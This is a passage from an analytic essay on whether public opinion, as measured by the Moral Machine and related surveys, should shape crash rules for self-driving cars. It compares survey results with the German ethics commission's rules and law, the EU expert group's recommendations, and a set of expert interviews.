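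Their best evidence came from an unpublished part of the website. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors who agreed to explain their decisions saw a slider for each of the nine attributes. A visitor who wanted equal treatment could move the slider to the middle. The team reported the final slider positions for 585,531 people. The table compares the three methods on the six attributes for which all three have results.

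| Preference | Moral Machine effect | Chose equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's second study | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 17.9% | Preference remained strong |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 61.1% | Preference remained strong |
| Lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | At most 46.9% | Preference remained strong |
| High over low status | 0.35 | 84.7% | Equality most common |
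| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | 88.8% | Equality most common |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 92.6% | Equality most common |

The exchange also confirms that Hölzer is wrong to swap the two percentages for saving more lives. Awad and colleagues write that this was the only question on which equal treatment wasn't the most common answer, and Bigman and Gray write that only the answers on lawfulness changed substantially in their second study. In these studies, the public therefore preferred to save more lives however the question was asked.

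The real disagreement is about age. The website set each slider's starting position based on the visitor's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that people stayed near it to avoid contradicting themselves. Two-thirds of users never touched the slider that people moved least. But a desire for consistency can't fully explain this, because people did abandon their earlier choices on status. Bigman and Gray's option is ambiguous, since "equally" could mean ignoring age or choosing at random, and nobody knows which meaning participants had in mind.

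People probably lean towards saving the young, but many would probably accept a rule that ignores age. Such a rule is therefore less likely to provoke a revolt than one would expect from the Moral Machine's figure of 0.49. It would still have opponents, since 38.8 per cent of people in the second study wanted cars to save the young even when they could choose equality. Neither team asked how angry such a rule would make its opponents.

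Bigman and Gray came closest to measuring public acceptability in their third study, when they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people in danger. The other's also depended on personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. But respondents had to judge the personal features together, so someone who would give children priority may have rejected the second car because it also favoured the rich. Those who preferred the first car may also have been willing to tolerate the second.

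Social status was the only attribute on which visitors' slider answers clearly contradicted their choices in the dilemmas. Awad and colleagues conclude that visitors had an implicit bias against low-status victims but "would probably be unhappy if this bias was actually acted on". This fits Bonnefon's explanation in his 2021 book that the team included status to show the limits of such data. In the 2018 supplement, the team describes the attribute more plainly, as a test of people's willingness to sacrifice characters of lower "social value", and adds that it doesn't endorse valuing some people above others or suggest that cars should do so.

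The result is good evidence for Bonnefon's view that public preferences should not dictate the rules, but it fits less well with his view that regulators should consult them. In the dilemmas, the preference for high status looked exactly as strong as the preference for law-abiding pedestrians, but only the second also appeared on the sliders. A regulator with only the dilemma data could not have seen this difference.

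### Do crash dilemmas frighten people?

Surveys about deadly crashes could lead to more deaths if they scare people away from self-driving cars. For their 2020 chapter, Bonnefon and colleagues tested for this deterrent effect with another Mechanical Turk survey, which 369 people completed. The main analysis covered the 264 who had never heard of the dilemmas. Half read three crash dilemmas before answering four questions about self-driving cars, and the other half answered the questions first. The questions were about how excited and how afraid participants were, how likely they would be to buy a self-driving car, and how safe they expected one to be.

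None of the four answers differed significantly between the groups. The authors also calculated Bayes factors, which here measure how much better the data fit a hypothesis of no effect than one of some effect. These were 7.4 for safety, 6.7 for buying, 5.8 for fear and 2.2 for excitement. The first three are reasonable evidence that the dilemmas did no harm. The fourth is weak evidence, and the group that read the dilemmas first was less excited by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. With 132 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a large effect but could easily have missed a small one.

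There's little reason to stop running surveys. The result doesn't conflict with the opt-out argument, because participants read about dilemmas without learning which rule real cars would follow. It also provides little evidence of how people would react to news of a real child's death.

A second, more informative analysis of the same survey covered all 369 people and controlled for their other characteristics. Prior exposure to the dilemmas had almost no relation to attitudes, except that people who had heard more about the dilemmas expected the cars to be slightly safer. A liking for technology was a much better predictor of all four attitudes, and people who usually drove themselves were more negative on all four.

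### What people say and what they do

All these studies collect stated preferences, meaning what people say they want in a hypothetical case. Awad and colleagues defended the method in 2020, arguing that nobody could yet observe what consumers would actually choose. But stated preferences don't account for the car's price, the alternatives or the neighbours' opinions. They also can't show whether crash rules matter to people who have other reasons for refusing to buy the car.

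Safety is a competing explanation, and Bonnefon's team has evidence for it. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon describes a survey of a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. The team asked roughly 1,000 of them how many accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. About 93 per cent thought they were at least 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and most thought accidents would fall by two-thirds or three-quarters. Another 1,000 ranked themselves against other drivers, and 5 per cent gave themselves the score meant for the best driver in the country.

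People wanted a self-driving car to drive at least as well as they believed they did. Those who thought they were 10 per cent better than average would accept a car that was 10 per cent safer. Those who rated themselves 70 to 95 per cent better than average wanted the car to eliminate about 90 per cent of accidents. Bonnefon concludes that a car that prevented 30 per cent of accidents would save many lives but still not interest most buyers. They would refuse it because they overrate their own driving, whatever moral rule the car followed. The survey supports his broader claim that adoption depends on psychology, but it gives regulators a reason to worry about safety records before crash dilemmas.

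Companies such as Waymo now sell driverless taxi rides to the public, so researchers can observe real choices. But ridership figures alone don't show which crash rules people prefer. Passengers don't choose a rule when they book, and people who stay away may dislike the fare, distrust the company or prefer to drive. Passengers may also never have thought about how the car treats pedestrians, so taking a ride doesn't show that they approve. A company could learn more by telling some customers, before they book, how its cars share risk between passengers and pedestrians, and then comparing how many of them still take the ride with how many of the other customers do.

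## How expert commissions have treated public opinion

In July 2016, a month after the Moral Machine went online, Germany asked an ethics commission to write rules for self-driving cars. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission, which included lawyers and philosophers. It published its rules in 2017. They were the only official guidelines of their kind when Awad and colleagues reported the Moral Machine's results in 2018, so the team compared the results with the rules.

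### The German rules

The commission and the public agree about animals but disagree about age. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, and website visitors' strongest preference was for sparing humans over pets. Visitors also strongly preferred to spare the young, but Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

Rule 9 also contains the commission's conflicting advice on whether to save the greater number. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, traces the conflict to two arguments in the commission's report. One comes from the Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to mere instruments. The other is that engineers write the program before anyone knows whom it will hurt, so if it lowers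 every road user's risk equally, everyone, including the person it later kills, has a reason to accept it in advance.

The commission declined to conclude from the second argument that one life may be offset against several. It then allowed that minimizing deaths might be permissible when several people are already in imminent danger, admitted that its members disagreed, and called for more research. Awad and colleagues read rule 9 as leaving the question open, and point out that the public would strongly support cars that sacrifice the few to save the many. Bonnefon would let public opinion decide when experts are divided in this way.

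Bonnefon and his coauthors are less sure that another rule in the German report, that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in it, would suit other countries. Attitudes to jaywalkers varied with the strength of a country's rule of law, so people in some countries may be less willing to accept a rule that depends on who caused the danger.

If policymakers bar self-driving cars from considering age, Awad and colleagues ask only that they explain the ban and prepare for a backlash when a car sacrifices children.

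### What became law

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act came into force in July 2021. It requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If some harm is unavoidable, it must give human life the highest priority.
3. If harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

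The ban on choosing by age therefore became law, against the preference recorded by the Moral Machine, but the ban on offsetting lives did not. Kirchmair notes that the Act neither forbids a car to sacrifice one person for several nor requires it to protect the larger group. He thinks such general rules leave manufacturers a lot of freedom. This is awkward for Bonnefon, who has said that carmakers must not make these choices for everyone else.

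International regulators have since limited that freedom for less automated cars. Hölzer cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems, which lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, doesn't cause a collision with another road user in its path, and doesn't force a car in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. A car that follows this rule can't swerve into one person to save five, even if the public would prefer that it did.

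It is unclear whether the German ban has provoked any backlash. Awad and colleagues predicted anger after a particular kind of crash, which may not happen until the law has been in force for years, so a calm reception for the Act would not refute them. People would be angry about a child's death under any rule, so to test the prediction, researchers would have to find out whether the public was angrier because the car had ignored the child's age.

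The public has reacted to a different rule, one that puts the safety of a car's occupants first. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) recalls that Mercedes-Benz met significant public criticism after saying it would design its cars this way. A German decree of 2022 now says that a self-driving car must not put the protection of its occupants above that of other people. Kirchmair describes this provision as a response to the company's statement and reports that it is nicknamed the "Mercedes rule". The episode suggests an unpopular rule can cause trouble before anyone dies. But the Moral Machine would have been a poor guide to the public's reaction, since its visitors only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers.

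### What a majority may not choose

Bonnefon's position assumes that policymakers are free to accept or reject the public's preferences, but on some questions the law may leave them no choice. Paulo and colleagues say that in a constitutional democracy almost any majority preference may become law, but not one that violates fundamental rights. They offer this mainly in defence of surveys. A preference isn't immoral just because it conflicts with today's law, and it may be a good reason to change that law.

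They are warier of a majority that votes against an identifiable minority. Their example is a country where 70 per cent of people are elderly and the majority votes to save the elderly over the young. Older visitors to the Moral Machine leaned towards saving the young, as young visitors did, so the preference does not seem to be just a bias of the young towards their own age group.

The legal objection takes two forms. The first appeals to equality, and Paulo and Kirchmair use it in their later book to conclude that cars should ignore age. If they are right, a regulator who learns that most people would save the child can't act on that preference, and can only explain why. But equality doesn't rule out all special care for children. Many countries have lower speed limits near schools, which are not generally seen as disrespectful to adults.

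The second appeals to human dignity, which the first article of Germany's constitution declares inviolable. Most German legal scholars take this to forbid offsetting lives at all, so public support for saving five people rather than one would make no difference. The Austrian legal scholar Iris Eisenberger reaches the same conclusion from dignity and the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

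Kirchmair disagrees. Shooting down a hijacked aircraft almost certainly kills the innocent people on board. A self-driving car usually weighs probabilities, such as a higher chance of injuring two people against a lower chance of injuring one, and nobody can say in advance who will die. He argues that the Convention doesn't prohibit programming a car to save the greater number, and that a state's duty to protect life may even favour it. He also counts the surveys against the strict reading of dignity, partly because most people should be able to accept how the cars are programmed, which is close to Bonnefon's own argument.

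The public can settle the question that divided the German commission if Kirchmair is correct, but not if the strict reading is, because the constitution would then have already settled it. Kirchmair's argument is the stronger one for rules that lower everyone's risk in advance. It is weaker for a car that detects five people ahead and one to the side and steers at the one, since that looks much more like the aircraft case.

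### The European report

The European Commission's expert group, chaired by Bonnefon, had fourteen members and worked from June 2019 to June 2020. Santoni de Sio, its rapporteur, describes its membership in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021). Besides Bonnefon, the group had four moral philosophers, including Santoni de Sio, four transport engineers, two lawyers, a data scientist, a traffic psychologist and a social scientist. The members spoke for themselves and not for the Commission or their employers, but they wrote their report jointly, so it is evidence of what Bonnefon was willing to sign and can't be read as his personal view.

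*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) makes twenty recommendations, of which the first, fifth and sixth matter most here.

Recommendation 1 requires, at a minimum, that self-driving cars not increase physical harm compared with conventional driving and that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or cyclists, face greater risk than before. Less congestion or pollution can't make up for more injuries. The test applies to each new model and each software update, so a company can't use a good average safety record to hide a dangerous car.

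In Recommendation 5, the expert group goes further and proposes using the cars to correct existing inequalities. Researchers would measure how much harm each type of road user suffers relative to the time they spend on the road. If cyclists fare badly, policymakers may require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, even if that leaves less room for others. The experts say this wouldn't value cyclists' safety more highly than other people's, because it would correct an inequality that partly results from how people drive now.

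In the same recommendation, the group suggests that cars might be more cautious around young children because children move less predictably. This reason doesn't depend on the worth of a child's life, and the German ban applies only once harm to somebody is unavoidable, so it doesn't obviously forbid extra care before that point. A regulator could use this to give the public some of the protection for children it wants, though it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a car should still save the child when it can no longer stop.

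Recommendation 6 covers crash dilemmas without specifying who should be saved. Under it, a car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if the car followed the principles of risk distribution throughout the events that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented it. The group's two main reasons are that letting a car actively choose which individual to hit may be legally and ethically impermissible, and that a car may be too uncertain about the outcomes to choose well. It may also be hard to identify the moment when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma.

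This is a sensible way to write rules for engineers, but it moves the moral choice to an earlier stage, when somebody decides how much room a car should leave a cyclist.

The group wants the public to take part in that decision. Inclusive deliberation is one of its eight guiding principles, along with others such as dignity and justice. The group says nobody can apply the other seven by "a mechanical top-down procedure", and that people from every part of society should be heard when the principles conflict. It applies this to both risk distribution and dilemmas, and elsewhere suggests citizen forums, in person and online. The group doesn't tell policymakers to follow a poll in any of the three recommendations. Recommendation 5 mentions research into whether people find such measures acceptable, but as one topic of study alongside deliberation.

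The report is less clear about how much power the public would have. It defines public deliberation as a process that engages people outside government in "discussions or decisions", which are very different things. Recommendation 6 calls on officials and companies to reassure the public about its approach and to deliberate with the public about what the approach implies. Doing both sincerely is hard, because people usually offer reassurance about things they have already settled. The group's own consultation was a workshop for researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts. That may have been all it could manage in a year, but ordinary citizens may have had nobody there to speak for them.

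### Passengers and cyclists

The two driving programs from Awad and colleagues' *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* show how much guidance the recommendations give. Applying Recommendation 5 requires knowing how long people spend on the road, which the example leaves out. Suppose that people spend 90 million hours a year in cars and 10 million on bicycles, whichever program the cars use.

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Passenger deaths per million hours | Cyclist deaths per million hours |
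|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 0.01 | 1.90 |

Both programs pass Recommendation 1, Program B only narrowly, at least if deaths are a fair guide to all physical harm. If the new cars frightened people into cycling 6 per cent fewer hours, the same 19 deaths would mean a higher risk per hour than before, and Program B would fail.

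Under Recommendation 5, Program A is clearly better than Program B. Program A cuts a cyclist's hourly risk by three-quarters, while Program B cuts it by a twentieth and gives nearly all the benefit to passengers. But whether Program A reduces the disparity between the two groups depends on how it is measured. The difference between their hourly risks falls from 1.11 to 0.33, while the ratio of a cyclist's risk to a passenger's rises from 2.25 to 3. The recommendation is to reduce disparities, but it does not specify which measure to use.

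A hypothetical Program C would kill 27 passengers and 3 cyclists. Both groups would face the same risk, 0.30 deaths per million hours, so Program C does better than Program A on equality, but it would kill ten more people. Recommendation 5 permits Program C because it requires only that help for one group not raise the harm to another above its present level, which for passengers is 80 deaths. It doesn't address whether the gain in equality justifies the ten additional deaths.

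That question is one of several left to the public. Measuring exposure in kilometres rather than hours would make cycling look more dangerous, because cyclists cover less ground in an hour. Someone also has to decide which groups to compare, and whether cyclists deserve extra protection because cars endanger them far more than they endanger people in cars. An engineer can calculate the table but has no special authority on these questions.

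The Moral Machine's 40 million answers don't settle the statistical problem either. The website's scenarios included no cyclists, and each covered a single crash. Awad and colleagues concede that such data can't solve the problem, but call the data a useful starting point for experiments on it. A citizen forum that debated the three programs would come closer to the question regulators face.

### Forty-six experts

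Commissions have to produce a common text, which can hide how much experts disagree. Milford and colleagues interviewed 46 experts separately. Thirty-three had worked directly on developing self-driving cars, ten worked in related fields such as traffic management, and three were regulators.

The interviewers described two crashes. In the first, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car. The car must either hit the boulder and kill its occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed the details to challenge each answer, for example by adding people, making someone a child or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

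| Response to the challenges | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their view of both crashes | 8 |
| Changed their view of the first only | 6 |
| Changed their view of the second only | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new view | 11 |
| Kept their view of both | 13 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Seventeen experts cited the number of lives to explain why they had or hadn't changed their minds. Ten put obeying the rules of the road first, and some of them would not have a car break the rules even to save more people. Ten cited responsibility, and eight of these would not sacrifice the pedestrian on the pavement however many people were in the car, because the passengers had chosen to take the risk and the pedestrian had not. Their position is very close to that of the German commission, which protects people who had no part in creating the danger.

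Other answers would break the German rules. Five experts wanted to know what sort of people the potential victims were, and one asked, "How valuable are they to society?" Three insisted that the car must always protect its occupant. These five were less egalitarian about social worth than the general public. When Bigman and Gray gave people the option of having cars ignore status, most chose it.

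The study is good evidence that experts have no shared answer that the public merely fails to understand. It is weaker evidence about how stable the experts' views are. The interviewers tailored the challenges to each person, so someone who held firm may have faced an easier challenge. Someone who changed their answer after learning that a pedestrian had broken the rules may also have been thinking carefully. Most of the 46 interviewees were developers, whereas Bonnefon would leave the decision to policy experts, who would have time to argue with one another.

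One of the six experts Milford and colleagues classed as evasive said the car had more than two options and should decide by "risk distribution", taking several principles into account. The European group had recommended roughly the same approach five years earlier.
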